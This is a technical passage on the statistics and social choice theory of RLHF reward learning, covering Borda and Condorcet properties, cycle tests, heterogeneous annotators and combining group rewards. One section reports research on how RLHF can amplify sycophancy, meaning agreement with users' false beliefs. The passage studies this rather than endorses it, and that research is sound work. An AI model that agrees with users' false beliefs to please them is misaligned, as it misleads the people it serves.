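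These people respond to which answer is longer but not to how much longer it is, and a linear reward can't represent that pattern. If length has enough weight to match the 60% who prefer C to B, when C is a hundred words longer, the reward predicts that nearly everyone will prefer D to B, because D is a thousand words longer. A negative weight on accuracy corrects much of this error by lowering the reward for D, which is by far the most accurate answer. The best fit gives length a weight of about 0.155 and accuracy a weight of about −0.02. As a result, B ranks just above A, even though everyone in the group prefers A to B.

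The fit makes this error because A and B differ by only one point of accuracy, so the error adds little to the loss on that pair. With a separate reward for each answer, A's Borda score would be 0.6 and B's 0.27. The error occurs because the rewards are restricted and people don't choose by the Bradley-Terry formula. If each person's choices had followed that formula with the same linear reward, the linear fit would have been exact.

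### One label per comparison

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice if it violates so many requirements. They answer that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. They assume that exactly one annotator states a preference between each pair of answers to a prompt. Different pairs may have different annotators, and the labels may form cycles. Under this assumption, they prove that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks any Condorcet winner first.

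The proof uses the fact that, with one label per pair, every share in the data is 0 or 1. An answer's Borda score therefore depends only on how many opponents it beat, so a Condorcet winner, which beat them all, has the highest score.

Ford's condition fails in that case, but a small penalty on squared rewards keeps the rewards finite and preserves their order. The equation in the Borda proof then gains a term on the right-hand side that also increases with the answer's reward, so more wins still mean a higher reward.

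The weak point is that the theorem's "Condorcet winner" is the winner among the collected labels, which may differ from the winner in the population. Suppose we draw annotators at random from the 60/40 group and have a different one judge each pair.

| Labels collected for the prompt | Probability | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B and C | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | A |
| B beats A and C | 0.4 | B |
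| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | three-way tie |

The population's Condorcet winner comes first on 36% of such prompts, and B comes first on 40%. The theorem is true on all of them, but it isn't about what most people want.

Xiao and colleagues support the assumption by citing Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who gave each labeler four to nine answers to rank. If one person ranks all the answers to a prompt, the labels contain no cycle and the Condorcet winner is that person's favorite. A then comes first on 60% of prompts and B on 40%. This is better for A, but the reward for each prompt reflects the preferences of whoever happened to be assigned it.

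A reward model also uses one set of parameters for all prompts, so it tends to give similar rewards to similar answers on similar prompts. If a thousand prompts are nearly the same question and a different annotator labels each, a model that treats them alike will fit the average of a thousand people's labels. That average is the pooled table, so B ranks first again. The one-label argument is therefore strongest for a model that memorizes its training prompts, which developers don't want a reward model to do.

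Under the assumption, reward learning can also violate Pareto optimality. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, three labels form a cycle, so all three answers get the same reward, even though the only person who compared the first answer with the second preferred the first.

### Training on majority labels

When a dataset has several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing those labels with a single one for the majority's choice. Training then ranks answers by the number of opponents they beat by a majority, a voting method called the Copeland rule. They prove that if everyone has a complete ranking and rewards are unrestricted, this method satisfies Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. It also ranks an answer first whenever more than half the group does. In the 60/40 group, A beats two opponents, B one and C none, so the order is A-B-C.

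Majority labels also fix the example with length and accuracy. The majorities give the order D-C-A-B, which a linear reward can produce by weighting length heavily and accuracy lightly. Xiao and colleagues report that *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves pairwise majority consistency for linear rewards trained this way, though these rewards can still violate the other requirements. That paper instead proposes a more elaborate version of the Copeland rule to meet those requirements. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent developers already reduce their labels to majority votes, mainly because they regard the minority's labels as noise.

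Majority labels help most when no reward fits, but they do the most damage when one does, because they don't distinguish a majority of 51% from one of 99%. Xiao and colleagues, who call a table that fits a single reward "BT-embeddable", also propose a requirement called preference matching. If 60% prefer the first of two answers, the policy should write it 60% of the time. They show that a distribution matching all the pairwise preferences exists exactly when the table is embeddable, and standard reward learning finds it. Training on majority labels would lose that match. For the patients, it would replace shares of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.90 with 1, 1 and 1, and the rewards would grow until something else limited them.

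*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also starts from these failures but looks for guarantees within methods that minimize a loss. Changing the weights in the loss can change which axioms it satisfies. In the 60/40 group, A overtakes B once comparisons between A and B count more than twice as much as the others. But no fixed weight protects every Condorcet winner, because the weight needed depends on the answer we are looking for. If a share p ranks the options A-B-C and the rest rank them B-C-A, the threshold is (1 − p)/(2p − 1), which is 4.5 for a 55% majority and 24.5 for a 51% majority.

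### When everyone agrees but some comparisons are hard

Uneven attention can make a table fail the cycle-sum test, and in an example by Xing it also makes the fitted reward rank the options in the wrong order. After careful thought, everyone in the example would assign rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C, but each pair's log-odds equal the difference between those rewards multiplied by the attention people give to that pair.

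| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Share at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | 0.60 |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 0.60 |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 0.88 |

The majority is right about every pair, but the fit ranks B first. Xing proves this with an approximation for small log-odds. When two shares are both near one half, the divergence between them is about one eighth of the squared difference in their log-odds. Finding the closest Bradley-Terry table then becomes an ordinary least-squares problem, in which we choose rewards whose gaps are as close as possible to the observed log-odds. With three equally frequent pairs, the solution gives each option a third of the sum of its log-odds:

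- A gets (ε + ε)/3 = 2ε/3.
- B gets (−ε + 5ε)/3 = 4ε/3.
- C gets (−ε − 5ε)/3 = −2ε.

B is ahead of A by 2ε/3, with an error of order ε³. Xing adds that the exact solution also ranks B above A at ε = 0.4, by about 0.12. By the Borda theorem, B stays ahead as long as it has the higher Borda score. This holds until ε reaches about 0.63, where the share preferring A to B is 0.65. Beyond that, A leads because the share preferring B to C is already so close to 1 that it can't rise much further.

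More data wouldn't help, because the example already uses exact shares, and neither would a more flexible reward model. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate the size of a reward gap from the attention people paid to it. With suitable attention, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 explain these shares, and so do rewards of 100, 1 and 0.

The table here is close to the one for the 60/40 group, which has shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 1. B's first place in that group is arguably a fair compromise between people who disagree, but in Xing's example there is nobody to compromise with, so B's first place is a mistake. As with the snack choices, we can't tell disagreement from difficulty using the shares alone. The argument that Borda finds a broadly acceptable answer works only if the weak majorities for A come from disagreement.

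### When the sign of a bias changes

A reward that doesn't fit the group's preferences can also mislead someone trying to predict what training will do. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study prompts in which a user states a false belief. Some answers agree with the user and others correct the error. Under weak optimization, the policy moves toward agreement if the agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the correcting ones.

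They predict this from the annotators' preferences by averaging, over every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one. If the table is embeddable, those log-odds are reward gaps, so their average equals the difference in average reward. Both numbers then have the same sign.

Their counterexample for tables that aren't embeddable has four answers. The model writes the two agreeing answers 10% and 50% of the time and the two correcting answers 30% and 10% of the time. Annotators prefer the agreeing answer with these shares:

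| | Over correcting answer 1 (30%) | Over correcting answer 2 (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing answer 1 (10%) | 0.414 | 0.126 |
| Agreeing answer 2 (50%) | 0.356 | 0.980 |

The average log-odds are about +0.316, which predicts that training will favor agreement. The fitted rewards favor correction instead, by an average of 0.066.

The share of 0.980 explains the difference. Its log-odds are 3.9, enough to outweigh the other three pairs. But the fit responds to errors in shares, and no share can be more than 0.5 away from an even split. The fit makes each answer's errors cancel. When we add up the errors for the two agreeing answers, the comparisons between them drop out, so the fit must match the average share in the remaining comparisons exactly. That average is 0.484, which means annotators choose the correcting answer slightly more often, so the fitted reward isn't obviously the number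 that is wrong.

Averaging shares instead of log-odds wouldn't give a reliable test either, because the test can fail even when the table is embeddable. Suppose all correcting answers have a reward of 0. Nine tenths of the agreeing answers beat them 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth beat them only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of these comparisons overall, but their average reward is −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however high the average share is.

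They also give a condition under which the sign of the average log-odds correctly predicts whether the fitted rewards favor agreement. Suppose all actual and fitted shares between agreeing and correcting answers lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted shares differ from the actual ones by ε on average. The fitted rewards then favor agreement whenever the average log-odds exceed ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With shares between 0.1 and 0.9, average log-odds of 0.316 are enough if the average error is below about 0.028. In the counterexample, the error is about 0.17 and one share is 0.98, so the condition is far from met.

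Shapira and colleagues then measured how often trained reward models give higher rewards to agreeing answers. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, generating more answers and keeping the one with the highest reward made agreement more common, while on the others it made agreement less common. They didn't have the annotators' preference shares for these answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of annotators' preferences from the effect of fitting the reward model. The two groups of answers also came from different instructions and may differ in style, which could explain part of the difference in reward.

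## How far real preferences are from a single reward

Few real groups satisfy every cycle-sum equation exactly, so we need to know how far their preferences are from the nearest table that a reward can reproduce. Thurstone's average error of 0.03 in the share of people preferring one nationality to another is one such distance. Other measures use log-odds or training loss, and they can rank the same tables differently. Sampling noise can also inflate the measured distance, because it produces nonzero cycle sums even in a group that fits a reward perfectly.

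### Separating the reward from the cycles

A table with many options has many cycle sums, some positive and some negative. We can summarize them in one number by averaging the squared cycle sums of all triangles. If people have compared every pair, this mean squared cycle sum is zero exactly when the table is embeddable.

We can also split the log-odds into a part that comes from a reward and a cyclic remainder. This is the combinatorial Hodge decomposition, which Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye applied to ranking in 2011. The reward comes from the same least-squares fit as in Xing's example. With m options and every pair compared, each option's reward is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by m. Subtracting the reward gaps from the log-odds leaves the remainder. For the pooled patients and nurses, the split is:

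| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum around the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.62 | 0.12 | −0.49 | 0.25 |
| Reward gaps | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Remainder | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

With three options, the remainder on each pair is always one third of the cycle sum. If we set C's reward to 0, the other two rewards are 0.57 and 0.04, which match the rewards from logistic training to two decimals.

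Summed over all pairs, the squared log-odds equal the squared reward gaps plus the squared remainders. The cross terms add up to zero because the remainder is the same on every pair and the reward gaps cancel around the loop. Here the squared log-odds add up to 0.637, of which the reward accounts for 0.617 and the remainder, or cyclic part, for 0.021. The cyclic part is about 3% of the total. In Condorcet's table it is 100%, because the best reward gives all three options the same score.

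With more options, the remainder on a pair combines all the triangles through it. Substituting the formula for the rewards gives

remainder(A,B) = (1/m) · Σ [ℓ(A,B) + ℓ(B,Z) + ℓ(Z,A)],

where the sum runs over all other options Z. Each bracket is the cycle sum of one triangle. It follows that the mean squared remainder is (m − 2)/(3m) times the mean squared cycle sum, so with a complete table the two measures carry the same information.

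If some pairs are never compared, part of the remainder can come from loops longer than triangles. Suppose people compare four options only in a ring: A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A. There are no triangles, and the remainder on each comparison is a quarter of the ring's cycle sum. The Hodge decomposition separates this inconsistency, called harmonic, from inconsistency within triangles.

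### Measuring the misfit in training loss

The excess loss is the part of the training loss that doesn't come from disagreement among annotators. It equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which training minimizes. For the pooled patients and nurses, predicting an even split on every pair gives a loss of 0.693, and predicting the true shares gives 0.668. The best single reward comes within 0.001 of 0.668 and achieves about 97% of the possible improvement over an even split, even though it can't fit the table exactly.

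The next table compares the measures, assuming that annotators compare each pair equally often. As before, the shares are for A over B, B over C and A over C.

| Shares | Cycle sum | Cyclic part of squared log-odds | Excess loss of best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.841, 0.841, 0.977 (Thurstone's model) | −0.42 | 0.3% | 0.0005 |
| 0.65, 0.53, 0.62 (everyone pooled) | 0.25 | 3% | 0.0008 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.29 | 35% | 0.021 |
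| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 (Condorcet) | 2.08 | 100% | 0.057 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 3.99 | 54% | 0.134 |

Only Condorcet's table has no reward part, but the last table has more than twice as much excess loss. The table from Thurstone's model has a larger cycle sum than the pooled table but a smaller excess loss. This can happen because the Thurstone table's most lopsided share is 0.977, and when a group is nearly unanimous, a large difference in log-odds corresponds to only a small difference in shares.

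When all shares are close to one half, the excess loss is about C²/72, where C is the cycle sum. This follows from Xing's approximation, since the fitted log-odds for each pair are off by C/3.

### Why noise looks like a cycle

Suppose a group's preferences fit a single reward exactly, and we collect k votes on each pair from different people. The observed shares differ from the true ones by chance, and these errors need not cancel around a loop. The variance of the observed cycle sum is approximately the sum of 1/(k·p(1 − p)) over the three pairs. With 100 votes per pair and shares near one half, the cycle sum is typically about 0.35 above or below zero.

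This is more than the true value of 0.25 for the pooled patients and nurses. At 100 votes per pair, noise adds about 0.127 to their expected squared cycle sum, while the real misfit adds only 0.062. With about 800 votes per pair, the true value would be two standard errors from zero.

Noise can also produce Condorcet cycles. The patients' preferences fit a single reward, but if a different patient answers for each of the three pairs, the answers form a cycle 11% of the time, counting both directions. With three votes per pair, the majorities form a cycle 4% of the time, and with eleven, about 0.15% of the time. But if the group is evenly split on all three pairs, the probability stays at 25% for any odd number of votes per pair.

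A fitted reward has excess loss on noisy data for the same reason. For a group that fits a reward exactly, the expected excess loss on the votes used for fitting is roughly

(m − 2)/(2mk)

for m options and k votes on every pair. With ten options and seven votes per pair, that is about 0.057, the same as for Condorcet's three groups with exact shares. A count of cycles or a figure for misfit therefore means little unless we also know how many votes each share is based on.

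### Testing a few triangles

The earlier check with eleven random triangles can detect a table that is far from embeddable, however many options it has. The proof by Georgakopoulos and Tyros starts with a way to repair a table, which keeps all the shares of one chosen option and changes every other share to balance its triangle with that option. The repaired table is embeddable because every triangle containing the chosen option is balanced.

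A triangle can be balanced by changing any one of its three shares, and its discrepancy is the largest of these three possible changes. For the pooled patients and nurses, the largest is the change to the share preferring B over C, so the discrepancy is 0.062. The repair changes each share by at most the discrepancy of its triangle. Averaging over all choices of the starting option shows that at least one choice repairs the table with an average change per pair no larger than the average discrepancy.

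If every possible repair requires an average change of at least ε, the average discrepancy is also at least ε. No discrepancy exceeds 1, so at least a fraction ε of the triangles are unbalanced. If ε is 0.1, 44 random triangles include an unbalanced one with a probability of at least 99%. If ε is 0.01, we need 110 triangles for a probability of two thirds. The test never rejects an embeddable table.

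But the test needs exact shares, which votes don't provide. Georgakopoulos and Tyros also left open whether such an efficient test exists when pairs are missing. Another question they left open is whether one could recognise a table that is the average of a given number of embeddable tables, as when several equal subgroups each have their own reward.

### Testing with a limited number of votes

*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* develops a test for noisy votes. It uses the earlier Markov chain, in which a marker spends a fraction π(A) of its time on A. An embeddable table satisfies

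(π(A) + π(B)) · p(A,B) = π(A)

for every pair. For the patients, 12/13 × 0.75 is indeed 9/13. For Condorcet's groups, the left side is 4/9 and the right side is 3/9. The test squares these differences and adds them up.

Sampling noise makes the square of an observed share too high on average. If people are evenly split and we ask two of them, the squared observed share averages 0.375, although the true share squared is 0.25. The test instead uses Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)), where Z is the number of the k votes that favor the option. With two votes, this is 1 if both people choose the option and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25. The test therefore needs at least two votes on each pair it uses.

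The main theorem concerns the smallest misfit that any test can reliably detect, measured as the root mean square difference between the actual shares and those of the nearest Bradley-Terry table. "Reliably" means that the worst-case probability of rejecting an embeddable table and that of accepting one with this much misfit add up to at most one half. If people compare all pairs, the smallest detectable misfit is of order

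1/√(nk),

where n is the number of options and k the number of votes per pair. The paper counts A against B and B against A separately, as for home and away games, so this takes n(n − 1)k votes. The constant in front isn't specified, so the theorem tells us how the requirement grows but doesn't give a sample size.

Adding options makes the test more sensitive when the number of votes per pair is fixed, because each option adds equations. If the total is fixed at N votes instead, adding options makes the test weaker, because the smallest detectable misfit with n options is of order √(n/N). The test also works when people compare only a random selection of pairs, with a total of order kn·log n votes. This avoids collecting votes on every pair, but it doesn't make misfit on the compared pairs easier to detect for the same total number of votes.

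The theory doesn't specify the constant, so the paper sets the rejection threshold by simulating Bradley-Terry data or by shuffling the real votes. Each step of the shuffling replaces a loop of votes, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, with the reverse loop. If the table is embeddable, both directions are equally likely, so repeating this step many times produces data that look as if they came from a single reward. In simulations with 10 to 100 options, the two methods gave similar thresholds.

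The paper then tests the Bradley-Terry model on sports results. For the eight cricket teams that played each other most often between 1999 and 2017, the test rejects the model over most of the time spans tried. For fifteen American football teams, the model fits a few recent seasons well but fails over longer periods. The paper attributes the cricket result partly to home advantage and suggests that the football result is due to changes in the teams' strength. Neither explanation involves a cycle, so a rejection by itself isn't evidence of cyclic preferences. For language models, the equivalent of home advantage would be a preference for whichever answer appears first.

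A misfit of order 1/√n can already make two standard rankings disagree, according to *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*. For example, suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 85% prefer B to C. The Markov chain ranks A first because it spends 43% of its time on A and 41% on B. Training with the logistic loss ranks B first because B has the higher Borda score. The two methods give the same rewards when a single Bradley-Terry reward fits the preferences exactly.

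### When the reward model can't tell answers apart

A reward model that computes rewards from features gives the same reward to answers with the same features. Dong studies how the list of features, called a representation, affects the excess loss.

Take a pair of answers and average the preference shares over all pairs that the representation can't distinguish from it. Call this average p̃. The excess loss is then exactly the sum of two divergences:

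- the embedding loss, between the true shares and p̃
- the agreement cost, between p̃ and the shares that the reward predicts.

The split is exact because the reward predicts the same share for all the pairs in such a group. It can at best match their average, and no choice of reward can capture the differences among them.

Dong's example has three answers with the same preference shares as in Condorcet's table. Their two features are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. A representation that contains only the first feature can't distinguish A from C, so they must get the same reward, although two thirds of people prefer C to A. With both features, every answer can have its own reward, but no choice of rewards fits the cycle.

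We can compute both losses when the two answers in a comparison are drawn independently at random from the three. With one feature, B is preferred to C by 2/3 and to A by 1/3, which averages to an even split, so the representation doesn't capture the cycle. Equal rewards fit this split perfectly, which makes the agreement cost zero, and the embedding loss is 0.038. Adding the second feature reduces the embedding loss to zero but raises the agreement cost to 0.038, so the total stays the same.

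More generally, adding features can't raise the total if training finds the best reward, because a reward can always ignore the new features. Dong nevertheless argues that both very coarse and very detailed representations can be suboptimal. The argument rests on a lower bound,

excess loss ≥ 2e + (L²/2)·P,

where e is the mean squared difference between the true shares and p̃. P is the probability that three randomly drawn answers form a cycle in which every majority is at least 1/2 + δ. It is weighted by p(1 − p) for the most lopsided pair, and L is the log-odds of 1/2 + δ.

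The cycle term arises because the errors in the three log-odds must add up to the cycle sum. For such a cycle, this sum has an absolute value of at least 3L. Three errors with a given total have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal, which gives a minimum loss. In the example with both features, the bound is 0.012, about a third of the true agreement cost.

Dong shows that as the representation becomes more detailed, e can only fall and a lower bound on P can only rise. But a rising lower bound on one term doesn't mean that the total loss rises. The bound is also very weak, because it subtracts 3e/δ² from a figure for the cycles in the full table. If a tenth of all triples form cycles with majorities of at least 60%, the bound is informative only if the representation already reproduces the shares to within about half a percentage point.

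The theorem also covers only rewards whose predicted shares are no more lopsided than p̃. Dong calls this condition mild, but the best reward for the pooled patients and nurses violates it, predicting 0.64 for A over C when the actual share is 0.62. A version for direct preference optimization has 8e in place of 2e. This seems to be an error, because with one feature in the three-answer example, the 8e version would imply a loss of at least 0.148, while the true loss is 0.038.

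Dong also considers repeated training, in which developers fit a reward, shift the model toward high-reward answers, and fit again to the new answers. Each round starts from the previous round's model, and the process can settle only when all remaining answers have the same reward. In a ten-round simulation, the total excess loss increased.

### Jokes, sushi and language model answers

Dong measures the embedding loss and the agreement cost on synthetic data and on three datasets of human preferences. The synthetic data come from several types of annotator. Each type has its own Bradley-Terry reward, which combines a shared ranking, a cyclic component that differs between types, and noise. The human data are ratings of jokes from Jester, rankings of sushi, and people's choices between chatbot answers from MT-Bench, with representations taken from pretrained language models. In all four cases,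 the embedding loss falls and the agreement cost rises as the representation gets more dimensions, and their total is often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. Dong plots these results but doesn't list the values.

Cycles don't explain the low point in the middle. In the synthetic data, each representation contains all the features of the smaller ones, so the best possible total can't increase as features are added. Any increase must come from the fitting, for example if the optimization stops early or weights the pairs differently from the loss. For direct preference optimization, Dong keeps the policy fixed and averages its implied rewards within each group of indistinguishable answers, so these averages aren't the best rewards for each representation.

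Noise may also explain part of the growing loss of agreement in the human data. A more detailed representation averages fewer votes into each share, which makes the cycle sums noisier even if the group's preferences fit a single reward. Dong doesn't report a correction for this.

Another limitation of the joke and sushi data is that nobody chose between two options. Dong derives the comparisons from each person's ratings or rankings, so one person's preferences can never form a cycle, and a pair that is hard to compare looks the same as an easy one. The conversion also counts a tiny difference in joke ratings as much as a huge one. We can use these datasets to study what happens when we pool people with different tastes, but not to test whether each person would answer consistently if asked about every pair.

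Si tests real choices between snacks and judgments of which images look more similar. In both experiments, the combined choices violate every single-reward model, whatever the link function. Si measures how far the observed shares are from the nearest table of shares that a mix of people could produce if each had their own reward, and checks whether sampling error could explain the distance. Differences between people explain the violations well without assuming that some pairs are harder to compare. This explanation also fits more of the data than one based only on difficulty, even though it allows fewer tables.

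Of these datasets, only MT-Bench contains human judgments of language model answers. Dong doesn't report how many triples of answers form a cycle, or whether a model that allows cycles would predict new votes better. To find out for a single prompt, we would need many votes on the same three answers. For the earlier population of three rotated groups, about 300 votes per pair would put the cycle sum two standard errors from zero, and about 900 would put each majority two standard errors from an even split. We could estimate the average misfit across many prompts with far fewer votes on each, if we subtracted the noise.

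Comparisons between whole models, as in Chatbot Arena, average over prompts as well as people, so they don't measure the same thing. Suppose three models' answers have weights of 9, 3 and 1 on half the prompts and equal weights on the rest. The preferences on each prompt fit a reward, but the table averaged over prompts has a cycle sum of 0.17, like the half-indifferent population.

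## Giving each subgroup its own reward

When no single reward fits a pool, as with the patients and nurses, developers can fit a separate reward for each group. That is easy if they know who is a patient and who is a nurse. Otherwise they have to infer the groups from the comparisons. Either way, they have to decide what one language model should write for people whose rewards conflict.

### Populations that look the same

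Suppose each person answers one question and the dataset doesn't record who they are. We observe only the pooled table, and very different populations can produce the same one. The first population below is the earlier one with opposite tastes, in which 60% give A, B and C weights of 9, 3 and 1, and 40% give them weights of 1, 3 and 9. In the second, 20% give them weights of 9, 3 and 1, and the other 80% are indifferent.

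| Comparison | 60% favor A, 40% favor C | 20% favor A, 80% indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55 | 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.55 |
| B over C | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| A over C | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 |

Collecting more votes of this kind can't tell us whether 40% of people want C or nobody does.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a general version. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that the weights differ between people. For any set of weights, if half the population has those weights and the other half has their negatives, every pooled share is 0.5.

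The proof shows that comparisons can't distinguish some populations. Two people with opposite feature weights together contribute the same votes, on average, as two indifferent people, so single comparisons can reveal only how many more people hold a given set of feature weights than hold its opposite. This surplus is 20% in both columns of the table. If we knew that nobody held opposite weights, perhaps because everyone values accuracy at least a little, one comparison per person could in principle be enough to distinguish populations.

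Asking each person to pick a favorite from three options removes the ambiguity. In the first population, 45% would pick A, 23% B and 32% C. In the second, 41% would pick A, 31% B and 28% C. Chidambaram and colleagues base the general result on a theorem that the economists Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved in 2012. If people choose from at least three options by Luce's formula, their choices determine the whole distribution of feature weights. The theorem requires that the options' features vary enough, that people's tastes not influence which options they see, and that extreme tastes be rare enough. It also assumes an unlimited number of people and doesn't give the number a developer would need.

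### Several answers from one person

The "necessity" of three-way preferences in the subtitle of Chidambaram and colleagues' paper holds only if each person answers a single question. Someone who picks a favorite from three options prefers it to both of the others, which gives two comparisons known to come from the same person. Two ordinary comparisons can serve the same purpose if the dataset records that the same person made both.

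*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies the simplest link, which is to ask the same person the same question twice. If people compare A and C afresh each time, those in the first population give the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. In the second, the probability is only 0.56, because most people are guessing. The test fails if people remember their first answer and repeat it, since indifferent people then look decided. We can also measure indifference directly by letting people say they have no preference.

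In the main model of *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026), people always choose the option with the higher reward, and a person's type is their list of feature weights. The paper shows that one comparison per person determines the average type, and two from each person determine the whole distribution of types.

To find the average type, we ask people to choose between two options whose features differ in a random direction. For each answer, we record the preferred option's features minus the other option's. Averaged over many questions, one person's recorded differences point in the direction of that person's feature weights, because the components at right angles to those weights cancel. Averaging over many people who each answer one question gives the average type.

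Variation between people is harder to measure because it depends on averages of products, such as one feature weight times another in the same person. One answer per person is enough to determine the average of any product with an odd number of factors. Two answers from the same person are enough when the number of factors is even, because the product can be split into two products that each have an odd number of factors.

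This seems to conflict with other results. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) and Halpern and colleagues both report that anonymous comparisons can't determine the average reward. For example, suppose two thirds of people choose A over B 70% of the time and the rest choose it 10% of the time. Together they choose A half the time, as if everyone were indifferent, but A's average reward is 0.17 lower than B's. Ge and colleagues avoid the problem by making two assumptions: all types have the same length, which puts everyone's rewards on the same scale, and developers can produce a pair of answers that differ in any direction they like.

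With enough comparisons from one person, we could fit that person's reward without using other people's data. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that this takes at least as many varied comparisons as the reward has features, which is unrealistic for a large reward model. Their calculation also assumes we know the person's exact choice probabilities, which we can't learn from a single answer to each question.

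### Fitting the groups

The usual way to fit several rewards at once is expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between estimating who belongs to which group and fitting each group's reward. Suppose the current estimate is that 60% of people give A, B and C weights of 9, 3 and 1, and the other 40% give them weights of 1, 3 and 9. The probability that a person is in the first group and prefers A to B is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and for the second group it is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. Someone who prefers A to B therefore belongs to the first group with probability 0.45/0.55, or 82%. If the same person also prefers A to C, the probability rises to 98%.

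The algorithm then refits both rewards. This person's comparisons get a weight of 0.98 in fitting the first group's reward and 0.02 in fitting the second's. Each group's new size is the average, across people, of the probability of belonging to it. The algorithm alternates between computing these probabilities and refitting until the estimates stabilize.

Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that the result can depend on the initial guess. The developers also have to choose the number of groups. The problem is worse with one anonymous comparison per person, because the two populations in the table then fit the data equally well.

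Chidambaram and colleagues tested a version that trains a separate language model for each group by direct preference optimization. They simulated people with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each simulated person made one choice between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The table shows how accurately the trained models predicted each group's preferences. For the mixtures, each group's figure comes from whichever model suited it best.

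| Training method | Personality 1 (30%) | Its opposite (30%) | Personality 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Mixture, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Mixture, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Using choices among three options improved accuracy for the two opposite groups, as the theory predicts, but accuracy stayed much closer to chance than to what the models achieved with known groups. Part of the gain may come from a choice among three carrying more information than a choice between two. Among the methods that weren't given the groups, a single model for everyone was the most accurate for the third group, probably because the opposite groups' preferences canceled out and left the third group's.

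In a second test, simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan each answered 32 questions in line with real polls from their country. The mixture had plenty of linked answers, but its accuracy averaged 73.5% across the four countries, compared with 73.0% for a single model. The single model was more accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. The groups can be identified in principle, but this experiment gives only weak evidence that doing so improves predictions much in practice.

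### A spread of rewards instead of groups

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who restated the Borda theorem for RLHF, also proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible rewards without sorting people into groups. In one version, each answer's reward follows a normal distribution with its own mean and spread, and the predicted share preferring A to B is the probability that a draw from A's distribution exceeds an independent draw from B's.

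This version can fit the pooled patients and nurses, which no single reward can. Means of 0.72, 0.18 and 0 for A, B and C, with spreads of 1, 1 and 2.1, reproduce the shares of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.62. Other spreads also work, but the widest is always that of C, which patients like least and nurses like most. A developer could use a wide spread as a warning that people may disagree about an answer.

We can't tell from a wide spread who disagrees, or whether the people who like C are the ones who dislike A. The method also can't recover information lost in pooling. If two equal-sized groups with opposite preferences bring every share to 0.5, equal means fit the data whatever the spreads are. With normal distributions, the majority always favors the answer with the higher mean, so this version can't reproduce a Condorcet cycle.

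Halpern and colleagues describe another method that needs no groups. It fits a small collection of rewards whose combined choices match the pooled shares. Three rewards, one for each ranking, would reproduce Condorcet's table. Many collections may match equally well, which doesn't matter if the aim is only to reproduce the shares, but it means we shouldn't treat the individual rewards as the views of real groups.

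### Combining the rewards

Suppose developers have found two groups and know their rewards exactly. If they also know which group each user belongs to, they can train a policy for each group. Otherwise they need a rule for combining the rewards.

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which learns several reward models and trains the policy to maximize the lowest of the groups' expected rewards. This is meant to protect minorities, whose preferences have little influence on an average. The next table compares this max-min rule with a weighted average when the policy must choose one answer. The larger group, 60% of people, has rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for answers A, B and C. The smaller group starts with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

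| Smaller group's rewards | Weighted averages of A, B, C | Lowest rewards of A, B, C | Best average | Best minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 0, 1, 0 | A | B |
| Doubled: 0, 2, 4 | 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 0, 1, 0 | C | B |
| Plus 2: 2, 3, 4 | 2.0, 1.8, 1.6 | 2, 1, 0 | A | A |

Doubling the smaller group's rewards makes C the best answer on average. The only change in the data is that the group answers more consistently, preferring C to B 88% of the time instead of 73%. This could be because its members care more about the question, read the answers more carefully, or agree more with one another. When a group's members disagree, the reward fitted to the whole group has smaller gaps between answers' rewards, so averaging across groups gives that group less influence.

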